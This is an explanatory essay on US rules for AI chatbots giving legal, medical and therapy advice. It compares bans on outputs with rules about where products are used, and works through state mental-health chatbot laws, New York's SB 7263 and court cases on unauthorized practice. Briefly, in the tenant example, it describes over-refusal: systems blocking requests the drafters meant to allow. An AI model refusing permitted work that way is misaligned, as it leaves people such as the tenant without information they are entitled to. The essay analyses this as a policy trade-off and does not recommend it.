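# Restricting what AI systems may say versus regulating where they are used: legal, medical and therapeutic advice

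## The two kinds of rule and the argument between them

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about eviction notices, chest pains and panic attacks. US law reserves much of the advice they want for licensed lawyers, doctors and therapists, and no chatbot has a licence. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased hiring software, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Legislators who want to address professional advice from AI can choose between two kinds of rule.

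An output restriction forbids an AI system to produce a kind of content, regardless of who asks or why. A ban on chatbots giving legal advice is one example. A context rule depends on the setting, which includes the purpose a company offers the product for, who uses it, in what role and under whose supervision. For example, a law requiring hospitals to train their staff before they use a diagnostic program is a context rule, and it does not restrict what the program may tell them.

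### From developer to user

A model reaches the person who acts on its answers through a short chain. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it into a product or a workplace, such as a legal-research service or a hospital's records system. Then comes the user, who may be a professional with professional duties or a lay person with nobody to check the answer. One company can fill two of these places. OpenAI trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose assistant, meaning a chatbot that its maker offers for no particular task. (The full chain in *Mapping AI Policy* has seven stages and begins with chip designers, but the early ones matter little for advice.)

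Usually more than one of these parties could have stopped a bad answer from doing harm. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked. Under a principle of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, liability in such cases should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that reasonable people will disagree about who that is.

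The clearest example of an output restriction is the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025), as introduced. It would have forbidden anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot to let it give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorized practice if a person gave it. Unauthorized practice means doing work the law reserves for licensed professionals. The ban would have covered law and the professions under thirteen articles of the state's education law, including medicine and psychology. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have protected the deployer.

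That bill places the duty on the deployer and exempts developers that merely license their technology to somebody else. But the deployer has to meet the duty with tools that the developer partly controls. The developer can train the model to refuse, the deployer can give it standing instructions, and either can add an output filter, a separate program that reads the model's inputs or answers and blocks those it assigns to a forbidden category. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, complained that the exemption spares the party with the most control over a model's behaviour, and gave ChatGPT as the example. ChatGPT is not quite the right example, because OpenAI operates it and would count as its proprietor under the bill. The complaint does fit the case of a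 small firm that rents a model from a large developer and runs a chatbot under its own name.

Context rules mostly apply downstream of the model's developer. Some apply to the deployer and depend on the product's intended purpose, a concept medical-device law has long used. Others apply to the professional who uses the system. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of a lawyer, who must verify citations whether they come from the Westlaw database or a language model. That duty does not limit what the model may produce.

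Legislators can also mix the two designs. On October 28, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law with a dozen definitions of "unsafe AI companion features". The law bans these features only when a companion chatbot interacts with a child under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It combines a list of forbidden behaviour, typical of an output restriction, with an age limit, which concerns the setting.

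Senate Bill 7263 has also been amended. The new text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), drops the ban on substantive advice, forbids operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner, and replaces private lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general. In July 2026 the Senate's page still listed the amended bill as before the Rules Committee. The original wording never became law, but it remains the clearest example of a rule restricting what AI systems may say.

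### What a licence adds to knowledge

The case for keeping chatbots out of law rests on more than lawyers' knowledge. Researchers reported in 2023 that a chatbot could pass the bar exam, but a law licence also brings a check of character, duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and a disciplinary system that can suspend the lawyer or order restitution, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) set out in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. Attorney-client privilege protects what the client tells the lawyer from third parties. A client harmed by a careless lawyer can sue for malpractice, and the lawyer's insurance, if there is any, can pay the claim.

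The same client generally has no malpractice claim against an unlicensed adviser, because they never had a lawyer-client relationship. Some losses also cannot be undone, whoever caused them, as when an immigrant misses a deadline in a deportation case. States therefore forbid unlicensed practice before it causes harm, and courts can fine or jail people who engage in it.

Medicine and psychotherapy work in much the same way. Practitioners train under supervision before they get a licence, and the licence brings a duty of care, confidentiality, a board that hears complaints and, usually, malpractice insurance. Confidentiality probably matters most in psychotherapy, where treatment depends on patients disclosing things they would tell nobody else. TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots* explains that licensing is meant to give people trained advisers who can be held to account.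 The New York bill's sponsors want professional advice to come only from licensed humans, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, and the sponsors' memo cites warnings from the American Psychological Association.

Licensing also protects licence holders from competition. Escher and colleagues, who favour enforcing the rules against chatbots, acknowledge that the ban on unauthorized practice has this effect. They cite research finding that lawyers complained about unlicensed advisers more often than consumers did, and that most enforcement officials reported few cases of serious injury to consumers in a given year. Without unlicensed advisers, many people would have no adviser at all.

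### A tenant's three requests

Americans have no guaranteed right to a lawyer in eviction proceedings, and *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) cites an estimate that as many as 90% of tenants facing eviction go to court without one. A tenant who comes home to an eviction notice might open a general-purpose assistant.

A tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice a landlord in the state must give before going to court over unpaid rent. The tenant then pastes in the landlord's notice, adds the date it arrived and the rent owed, and asks whether it is valid and what to file in reply. Suppose the assistant declines and recommends a lawyer. The tenant then pastes the same notice again, says a friend received it, and asks what the friend could argue.

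That last request is a rewording. A rewording asks for the same substance in different words, whether or not the person intends to get round a limit. The tenant may be trying to trick the assistant, may be embarrassed, or may have a friend in the same building with the same landlord. "Jailbreak" is a narrower term for an input that someone deliberately writes to make a model give an answer its developer or deployer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Apostol Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly described "misuse" of an AI system as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions its owner has placed on it.

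Under New York State Senate Bill 7263-A, an operator's liability can depend on the user's intent. The operator is not liable if the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing" the safeguards. On a plain reading, the operator does not have that defence if the user reworded a question without meaning to get around them.

According to Escher and colleagues, legal doctrine usually lets anyone give out general legal information but allows only lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation. An output restriction on legal advice would therefore let the assistant answer the tenant's question about notice periods but require it to refuse the one about the tenant's own notice. It must also refuse the question about the friend's notice, since the friend's situation is just as particular. Whether it will is less certain, because the model and the filter have little information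 beyond the text, and a law student with a homework problem might type nearly the same thing.

Systems can also make the opposite error, called over-refusal, by refusing or blocking requests that the rule's drafters meant to allow. Roberts, writing for Bloomberg Government, expects that providers afraid of lawsuits would disable features that come close to legal help. The tenant would then lose the answer about notice periods too.

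A context rule applies equally to all three requests because it depends on where the conversation takes place. If a legal-aid office gives its lawyers the software, they may ask it all three questions, and the lawyer who signs the tenant's papers is responsible for them. If a company sells the software to the public as an eviction adviser, the rule might require the company to test it on eviction cases or have a lawyer review its drafts. Those duties would cover the friend's notice as well as the tenant's own, so the tenant would gain nothing by rewording the request.

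The tenant in the example, though, is using a general-purpose assistant alone, and whether the rule applies depends on its scope. A rule that covers only products sold as legal services would not apply to any of the conversation, including the request for advice on the notice.

### The case for context rules

Supporters of output restrictions argue that chatbots should not do the work of licensed people because their answers do not come with the protections of a licence. They also argue that a ban applies before anyone is hurt and does not require anyone to find out what users did with the answers. Escher and colleagues think the authorities should already be using unauthorized-practice law against chatbots, without waiting for new statutes.

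The opposing argument draws on an older dispute about where safety belongs. Engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Work on the safety of large language models has tended to examine the model by itself, for instance by checking whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked this approach in a 2024 essay, comparing the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) highlighted that comparison. In a passage reposted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that lawmakers should regulate applications in high-risk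 areas, including healthcare, and leave the development of models alone. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

The case for context rules in professional advice depends on four premises. Each could be false even if the others are true, and the following sections test them against statutes, experiments and court decisions.

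1. Nobody can draw the forbidden category clearly. The tenant's question about notice periods and the question about the notice itself look far apart, but the tenant could get from one to the other a detail at a time, adding first the months of rent owing, then the date on the notice, then its wording. Roberts objects that the original New York bill defines none of its key terms. It also leaves courts to decide whether a chatbot would have broken the licensing statute if it had been a natural person.

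2. Nobody can enforce the restriction, because rewording gets the same substance. The tenant who asks about a friend needs no technical skill and may not even know that there is a rule to evade. If the assistant answers, the tenant has the advice.

3. Harm depends on the setting more than on the words. A mistaken paragraph about defences to eviction should do little damage on the screen of a legal-aid lawyer, who is likely to spot the mistake. The same paragraph can cost the tenant the apartment if the tenant relies on it and misses the real deadline.

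4. Context rules avoid these faults. Without this premise the other three show only that output restrictions work badly, and lawmakers might put up with that for want of anything better. It requires that a regulator can tell what a product is for more easily than whether an answer is advice, and that companies cannot relabel a product as easily as a user can rephrase a question. It also requires that somebody can see how people use the system. Curl and Rozenshtein regard the deployer as one of the most promising places to regulate, but they warn that rules at that end of the chain often depend on monitoring particular uses, which may be difficult at scale.

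## What the laws on AI advice prohibit

The laws that states have passed are narrower than New York's original bill, which would have covered the work of lawyers, doctors, architects and many other professionals. Those described below all concern mental health, so they do not affect the tenant with the eviction notice. Most are context rules, or a mixture of context rules and output restrictions. Newspapers and legislation trackers often call them bans on AI therapy, which makes them sound like purely output restrictions.

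Whether a law restricts what an AI system may say depends on its trigger, the fact that must be present before anyone has broken the law. In these laws, the trigger is a claim someone makes about the system, an offer of a service to the public, the task someone programmed the system to do, or the content of an answer. Only a rule triggered by the content of an answer is an output restriction in the strict sense.

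### What triggers each prohibition

Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, restricts only what companies claim about their AI systems. Developers and deployers may not tell the public that a system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). A company that makes no such claim may let its chatbot discuss panic attacks with users.

Nevada had passed a broader version the year before. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from stating or implying that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, that users can get such care by chatting with it, or that any part of it, including an avatar, is a therapist, counsellor or doctor. The ban also covers such statements when a company knowingly programs the system to make them about itself.

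Colorado's law belongs with Tennessee's, although Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that it "prohibits AI therapy chatbots". The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* has one section for licensed professionals and another for everybody else. The second restricts the wording in a system's "advertising, interface, or outputs". That wording may not imply that the output comes from a licensed therapist, has a therapist's endorsement or is as good as a therapist's services. It also may not represent that the system provides psychotherapy, or lead a reasonable user to think that the conversation is protected by something like a therapist's confidentiality. Because the section covers outputs, a company would breach it if its chatbot introduced itself as a psychologist. But the section does not stop a company from offering a chatbot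 that works through a user's depression with them, as long as the company doesn't present this as psychotherapy.

Four states regulate the offer of a service. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows an individual, corporation or entity to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, including through internet-based AI, only if a licensed professional conducts them. The same clause would prohibit a person without a licence from opening a counselling practice in Chicago, so it is a licensing rule that legislators have extended to software. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats the clause almost word for word.

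The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also forbids providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public without a licensed professional, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another firm, Orrick, notes that a breach may count as an unfair trade practice. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the rule to "mental health services" and binds only corporations and entities. Its definition of a mental health professional includes certified and rostered practitioners, so the professional does not need a licence.

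Nevada's second prohibition is the only enacted rule covered here that depends on what a system was built to do. A company may not make available a system "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would amount to professional mental health care if a human provided it. Nevada separately forbids public schools to use AI in place of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker for pupils' mental health, which is a clear example of a context rule.

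New York's original bill is the only measure in the group whose prohibition depends on what the AI's answer says. The table includes both the original and amended versions for comparison.

| Law and date in force | Trigger | Whom it binds | Penalty and enforcer | Main exemptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee SB 1580, July 1, 2026 | Claim that a system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | Developers and deployers | Private lawsuits | — | LexBlog |
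| Colorado HB26-1195, August 12, 2026 | Claim that output equals a licensed therapist's services, that the system provides psychotherapy, or that therapist-style confidentiality applies | Any person | No penalty of its own; consumer-protection law governs defects | Wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat and carry a disclaimer; training; supervised research | Colorado General Assembly |
| Nevada AB 406, July 1, 2025 | Claim that a system can provide professional care; design "specifically programmed" to provide it | Whoever operates or provides an AI system | Up to $15,000 per violation; state health division | Statements about self-help products; administrative tools for professionals | Nevada Legislature |
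| Illinois HB 1806, August 1, 2025 | Offer: to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy | Individuals, corporations, entities | Up to $10,000 per violation; Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Religious counselling; peer support; self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy | Illinois General Assembly |
| Maine LD 2082, July 2026 | Offer of therapy | Any person | Possible unfair trade practice | Approved research; tools with federal health authorization | Orrick and Morrison Foerster |
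| Vermont Act 156, June 17, 2026 | Offer of mental health services | Corporations and entities | Consumer-protection remedies; attorney general and private parties | Approved studies; tools whose services a professional reviews and approves | Vermont General Assembly |
| Rhode Island S 2197, June 22, 2026 | Offer of therapy | Individuals, corporations, entities | Penalty stated only for breaches of confidentiality; state health office may investigate | As in Illinois, plus federally cleared tools and approved research | Rhode Island General Assembly |
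| New York S7263 as introduced, not enacted | Content: a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorized practice from a person | Proprietors of chatbots | Private lawsuits for actual damages | Developers that license their technology to a proprietor | New York State Senate |
| New York S7263-A, not enacted | Claim: impersonation of a licensed practitioner | Operators of chatbots | Up to $15,000 per day; attorney general | Impersonation that a user brings about by intentionally circumventing safeguards | New York State Senate |

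### The same answer in three products

Suppose someone with panic attacks asks a language model for a programme of exercises to overcome them, and the model supplies one. Whether anyone has broken the law depends mostly on the product the model runs in.

If the product is a general-purpose assistant, its company is safe in Tennessee and Colorado, because it has made no claim. It should also be safe in Nevada, because nobody programmed the assistant specifically for mental health care. Illinois is less clear, because the company also must not "provide" therapy, which the Act defines as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. A regulator could argue that a programme of exercises for panic attacks is such a service. The company would reply that the phrase "otherwise offer" makes providing and advertising two ways of offering a service, and that it doesn't offer its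 assistant for any particular task. It could also point to the exemption for self-help materials, though it is unclear from the Act whether a chatbot's answers are "materials".

A company that puts the same model into an app and sells it as an "AI therapist" very probably breaks all seven enacted laws.

Suppose the company renames the app a "wellness coach" and adds a notice that it is no substitute for clinical care. Tennessee's law would no longer apply. Colorado's law exempts coaching, journalling and mood monitoring, among other uses, if the tool carries such a notice and does not diagnose or treat a disorder. An app that treats panic disorder would lose the exemption, but even then Colorado forbids only the claims. In Illinois, Maine and Rhode Island, the company would argue that it offers self-help or coaching, not therapy, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the regulator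 gives to what the app does rather than what it is called.

A company would find it harder to avoid Nevada's design rule by renaming its product. The exemption for self-help protects advertisements and other statements about a product, but does not mention the product itself. A company that built an app to treat panic attacks could therefore be in breach whatever it calls the app. The state would have to prove what the company programmed the system to do, but the company's standing instructions to its model would be fairly good evidence.

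Under New York's original wording, either all three companies would be liable or none would. They would be liable if a person would need a psychologist's licence to give those exercises to that user, whatever the companies called their products. This is an advantage over the laws that states have enacted, which a company can sometimes avoid by relabelling a product, even where a user gains nothing by rewording a question. The disadvantage is that the general-purpose assistant would also have to refuse.

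### Definitions and penalties

The four laws on offering services are similar, but differences in their definitions could decide a case. Rhode Island copied the Illinois definition of therapy but left out the word "improve", so its law covers only services to diagnose or treat. That makes it easier to sell an app for stress or sleep in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

Vermont's definition of mental health services covers those delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision means the final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. Read literally, the "and" requires both, so a chatbot that consoles and advises people but never settles on a diagnosis or treatment provides no mental health service. A court might well reject that reading, because the Act's stated purpose is to protect people from psychological harm, including death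 by suicide. Unlike Illinois, Vermont has no exemption for self-help materials, so a company that loses the argument over "and" has fewer other defenses.

Illinois does not forbid chatbots from consoling people. Its Act counts "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" as therapeutic communication only in a clinical or professional setting. The term "therapeutic communication" appears in the clause on what licensed professionals may let AI do, not in the prohibition that applies to the general public.

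The states also differ on how to treat software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has already examined. Rhode Island exempts any AI tool that the agency has reviewed and cleared. Vermont lets professionals use such products if a professional prescribes or recommends them. Illinois has no such exemption, so the Act as written would still require a company with an FDA-cleared therapy program to have a licensed professional conduct the service. Colorado, oddly, exempts products that the agency has authorized to deliver behavioural health interventions only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, which must exclude many of them.

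Penalties vary even more. Illinois can fine a violator up to $10,000 after a hearing, with the amount depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Nevada must sue to recover its penalty of up to $15,000. Vermont gives private parties the same rights they have against any business that breaks its consumer-protection law. Rhode Island's health office may investigate violations and write regulations, but the state's Act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, not for offering unlicensed therapy.

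Rhode Island was tougher on companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting personal relationship with the user. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a separate law for them, in force from January 1, 2027, with civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Becker's Behavioral Health gives January 2027 as the starting date of the therapy law, apparently a confusion of the two laws. Nixon Peabody gives June 22, 2026, which fits the act's provision that it takes effect on passage.

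### The Illinois law in practice

Representative Bob Morgan, who introduced the Illinois bill, explained it by citing stories of AI pretending to be a licensed therapist. Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025) reproduces his statement to Mashable that people in crisis had unknowingly turned to AI and ended up engaging in dangerous, even lethal, behaviour. He called the law a way to "pause the unchecked expansion" of AI in the state.

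The Illinois law comes close to banning dedicated therapy apps. A company that sells one to the public can leave the state, put a licensed professional in charge of the service, or stop presenting the product as therapy, though the department may still consider it therapy. The second option is limited because the Act also forbids licensed professionals to let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients. An Illinois therapy practice therefore has almost no lawful way to use a chatbot that talks to clients about their treatment, even if a professional supervises it.

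The law does much less about a person in crisis who opens ChatGPT knowing that it is a chatbot. General-purpose assistants have remained available in Illinois since the Act took effect, and the Act doesn't require them to handle a crisis. So the same model can be withdrawn from the state as a therapy app but remain available on the same user's phone as an assistant, where no therapist supervises it either. Whether that leaves people safer depends on which product they would otherwise have used and how well each one handles a crisis.

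### Why counts of "banning" states differ

In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Becker's Behavioral Health had named the same seven earlier that year, relying on a Transparency Coalition report. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* gave a different list in April, consisting of Idaho, Nevada, Utah, Illinois and Tennessee.

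Timing explains part of the difference, since Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island all acted later, but it does not explain why Idaho is missing. According to MultiState, Idaho enacted its law in the same week as Tennessee, and both laws prohibit chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals. A list that includes Tennessee should also include Idaho and Nebraska. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that on April 14 Nebraska prohibited conversational AI services from representing themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.

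Sorting the laws by trigger gives steadier numbers:

- Five states forbid offering AI therapy to the public without a professional, or building a system for it: Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont.
- Four more forbid only the claim: Colorado, Idaho, Nebraska and Tennessee.
- None of the nine forbids an AI system to give a particular kind of answer whoever asks and whatever the product is for.

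The list of seven consists of the first five and two of the four that regulate claims. Even where a state does forbid a kind of product, the word "ban" can mislead. Adams (2025) answered "Yes" in the Nevada Independent article *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* and wrote that the law stops companies from creating a system that would simulate a professional. That is a fair summary for a product built to be a therapist, but a reader could easily think the statute also forbids ChatGPT from discussing depression with anyone in Nevada, which it does not.

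MultiState's map includes Utah, although the state has no such ban. Utah's House Bill 452 permits mental-health chatbots if the company discloses that they are AI and follows rules on users' data. Like the Illinois law, it is a context rule because it applies to products for a particular purpose, but it imposes duties rather than a prohibition. Admitting that an app is for mental health can shut a company out of the whole Illinois market, which gives it a strong reason to call the app something else. The company has less to lose by admitting this in Utah.

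California's legislature also passed a bill on AI and mental health professionals. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly on August 30, 2026, and 40 to 0 in the Senate the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but LegiScan's history shows no override attempt.

### New York's bill, clause by clause

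The sponsor of New York's Senate Bill 7263 presented it as a bill about false identity. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, compared a chatbot that invents a medical licence to a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill with bad advice. The bill's original text went well beyond that comparison.

The bill defined a chatbot as any program that simulates human conversation to provide information and services, with no minimum size and no exception for tools that a professional supervises. The "proprietors" it bound included government bodies, so a city that ran a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing law would have had the same legal exposure as OpenAI.

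The bill's central clause banned substantive advice. To apply it, a court would ask whether a person giving the chatbot's answer would need a licence. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* lists dentistry, architecture, social work and psychoanalysis among the professions the bill covered. An answer to a homeowner's question about moving a wall might therefore have fallen under the bill, as would an answer to a patient's question about a lump.

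This test takes a little account of context. A clerk who drafts a brief for a lawyer does not practise law, so a chatbot that did the same would presumably pass. But when a lay person uses a chatbot alone, the result depends on the content of the answer. Nevada's design rule uses the same comparison with a natural person, but applies it to what a company built the system to do rather than to each reply.

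Another clause required companies to display a notice that the user was dealing with an AI program. The notice had to be in the language of the conversation and at least as large as any other text on the website. The bill also ruled out disclaimers as a defence, so a company could not have used the notice as one.

The bill left enforcement to the public. Anyone could have sued for actual damages, and a plaintiff who proved a wilful violation could also have recovered costs and lawyers' fees. The bill set no minimum award, so somebody who lost a few hundred dollars through a wrong answer would have had little reason to sue unless they could show wilfulness, while a patient with a serious injury might have had a large claim. Perkins Coie thought the bill might do more to increase the risk of lawsuits than to curb unlicensed practice. A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026),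 whose members hold one of the licences the bill covered, supported it in a memo.

In the Bloomberg Government article, Oliver Roberts considered the bill's most serious flaw to be the mismatch between its purpose and its text. The title refers to chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals", but a company could have been liable without any false claim of a licence.

The amendment of May 26, 2026 removed most of that mismatch by narrowing the text to match the title. The New York State Senate's new version forbids only impersonation, so a violation now depends on a claim about who is giving the answer rather than on the answer's content. This makes the bill similar to Tennessee's law, though the bill covers many more professions. An operator cannot use as a defense that it did not know chatbots may not lawfully practise. The definition of an operator no longer mentions government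 bodies, but it now covers a company's affiliates and beneficial owners.

The amended text no longer gives people the right to seek damages from a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, though Gonzalez had argued for that right in March and the title still includes "liability for damages". The attorney general could instead seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and would have to run a website for complaints.

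The bill has not become law. The Senate's technology committee approved it 6 to 0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Rules Committee in June 2025 and again on June 5, 2026, without a Senate floor vote in either year. The matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *A06545*, had reached the calendar for a final reading on June 1. Legislators went home that week after a session in which they moved from regulating AI developers towards regulating how people use AI, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The two-year session ends with 2026, so unless both houses take up Senate Bill 7263 in the last weeks of the year, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

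## Where information ends and professional advice begins

New York's original bill would have required a court to decide whether a person giving the chatbot's answer would need a licence. Courts have faced that question for decades in cases about secretaries, estate agents, books and software. The first premise of the case against output restrictions is that nobody can draw a clear line between information and professional advice. If the courts already have a workable line, legislators could adopt it.

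### Three tests for legal advice

Courts usually start by asking whether someone has applied the law to a particular person's facts. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) describes this as the traditional view of legal advice, and adds that only humans could do it before language models. A model given a statute and a set of facts will now produce an analysis that may look very much like a lawyer's.

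Courts also ask whether the work takes legal judgment. In 1999 a federal court in Texas considered Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with over a hundred legal forms for use at home. Its maker, Parsons Technology, argued that practising law requires more personal contact than a publisher has with a reader. According to the Casebriefs summary, the court disagreed because merely advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill and knowledge, and so amounts to practising law. Escher and colleagues note that the Texas legislature then changed the law so that software carrying a disclaimer does not count as practising law. An appeals court vacated the decision the same year, according to the citation in *Skirting the Ethical Line* (2013).

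The third test is reliance, and courts have meant at least two things by it. One is a personal relationship of trust. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote a book called *How to Avoid Probate!*, and the New York County Lawyers' Association asked a court to punish him for contempt. The New York Appellate Division (1967) ruled against him, but Justice Stevens dissented, reasoning that a book has no relationship of confidence with any particular reader and that people may represent themselves at their own risk. The state's highest court then reversed the order and adopted the dissent, according to vLex's *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey* (1967). *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1966 Connecticut decision that Dacey's booklet on trusts and tax went beyond information into legal advice.

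The other meaning is reliance in fact. Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a secretarial business and helped customers with their divorce papers. She never claimed to be a lawyer, but the Florida Supreme Court found in 1978 that she had practised law to the extent that her customers relied on her to prepare the forms properly. The court allowed her to sell blank forms and type up what customers had written, but not to correct their mistakes.

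All three tests came up in a 2011 class action against LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online. Customers answered a questionnaire, software used the answers to fill in a template, and an employee checked the result for spelling and consistency. Two Missouri customers who gave the same answers got identical documents. The named plaintiffs never thought they were getting legal advice and did not argue that their documents were flawed. In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri nonetheless let most of the case go ahead. The site's blank forms were lawful, because buyers choose the provisions themselves and know they are responsible for getting them right. The questionnaire was different because, in the words of the company's advertisement, "LegalZoom takes over".

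Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* objects that customers who use the questionnaire also choose the provisions, by answering the questions. That seems right, and it leaves the decision resting mostly on the court's other reason, that LegalZoom's employees checked the documents and had programmed the questionnaire using Missouri law. It is unclear how that reason applies to a chatbot, because people trained the model, but nobody wrote a decision tree for Missouri wills and no employee reads the customer's answers.

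Payment can also matter. Missouri's statute defines "law business" as advising people on the law "for a valuable consideration", and the state's courts let estate agents fill in standard forms only if they don't charge extra. Under that definition, a chatbot might be providing legal services to paid subscribers but not to free users who read the same words.

### The equivalent lines in medicine and therapy

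Medical licensing statutes tend to list activities. New York's defines medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease, pain, injury or physical condition. Anyone may publish an encyclopaedia of diseases, since it diagnoses nobody. The practice of medicine begins when someone decides what is wrong with a particular patient or what that patient should do about it, so the tests about facts and judgment carry over fairly well. Reliance does less work here, because the doctor-patient relationship mainly settles whether a patient can sue for malpractice. (Software that helps with diagnosis also falls under federal device law, which has tests of its own.)

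The line is harder to draw in therapy because the treatment is largely talk, and no prescription or court filing marks where support becomes treatment. Conventionally, treatment applies a clinical method to a disorder, support offers encouragement, and coaching and wellness services help people pursue goals that healthy people also have. Illinois blurs this distinction by defining therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, asks whether that covers meditation apps that teach stress reduction or journalling apps that track moods. Ash, a company that markets its product as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois and told them that the state was still working out its policies. But Ash's product was probably covered under any reading of the law, so its withdrawal is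 weak evidence about the borderline apps.

### Putting the examples through the tests

The table applies the three tests to the tenant with the eviction notice, to a patient with kidney disease who wants to take ibuprofen for a sore back, and to someone who has panic attacks. Reliance here means actual reliance.

| Request | Applies rules to one person's facts? | Takes judgment? | Reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
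| Tenant asks how much notice the state requires | No | No | Yes, if the tenant plans around the answer |
| Tenant asks whether the notice is valid and what to file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant asks the same about a friend's notice | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the friend is not in the conversation |
| Patient asks for the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen | No | No | Yes |
| Patient mentions kidney disease and asks whether to take it | Yes | Little, since standard guidance covers it | Yes |
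| User asks how breathing exercises ease panic | No | No | Some |
| User describes the day's panic attacks every night and gets only reassurance | Hardly: the facts are personal, but the reply applies no clinical rule to them | Little | Strong |

The tests give the same result for the tenant's own notice, which any court would probably call legal advice, but different results for much of the rest. The patient with kidney disease gets an answer fitted to one person's condition, which looks like medical advice. But the answer involves very little judgment, which is what matters under the judgment test, because the same warning could appear on a leaflet for everyone with kidney disease and tell a reader with the disease exactly the same thing.

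By contrast, the tests about facts and judgment find almost nothing in the nightly conversations about panic, because the assistant never picks a treatment. Yet this user may depend on the assistant more than any other user in the table. A psychologist would probably recognise that dependence as part of what makes therapy both powerful and risky.

Reliance also fails to separate the cases at the top of the table. Almost everyone regards the state's notice period as general information, but a tenant who gets the wrong number can miss a deadline. If legislators care about reliance because it leads to harm, they would have to restrict some plain facts too. A rule that instead distinguished facts from judgment would not cover the user who talks to a chatbot about panic attacks every night.

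### How a conversation becomes advice

A court can examine a book or questionnaire as a fixed text, but a conversation changes with every message. Suppose the tenant never pastes in the notice, and first asks how much notice a landlord must give before going to court over unpaid rent. The tenant then mentions that the rent is two months late, and goes on to ask whether a notice sent by email counts, whether it matters if the landlord has overstated the debt, and what a tenant would normally file in that case. Each answer might appear in a printed guide for tenants, but together they give the tenant an assessment of one particular notice and a plan for responding to it. It would be difficult to identify which reply turned information into advice.

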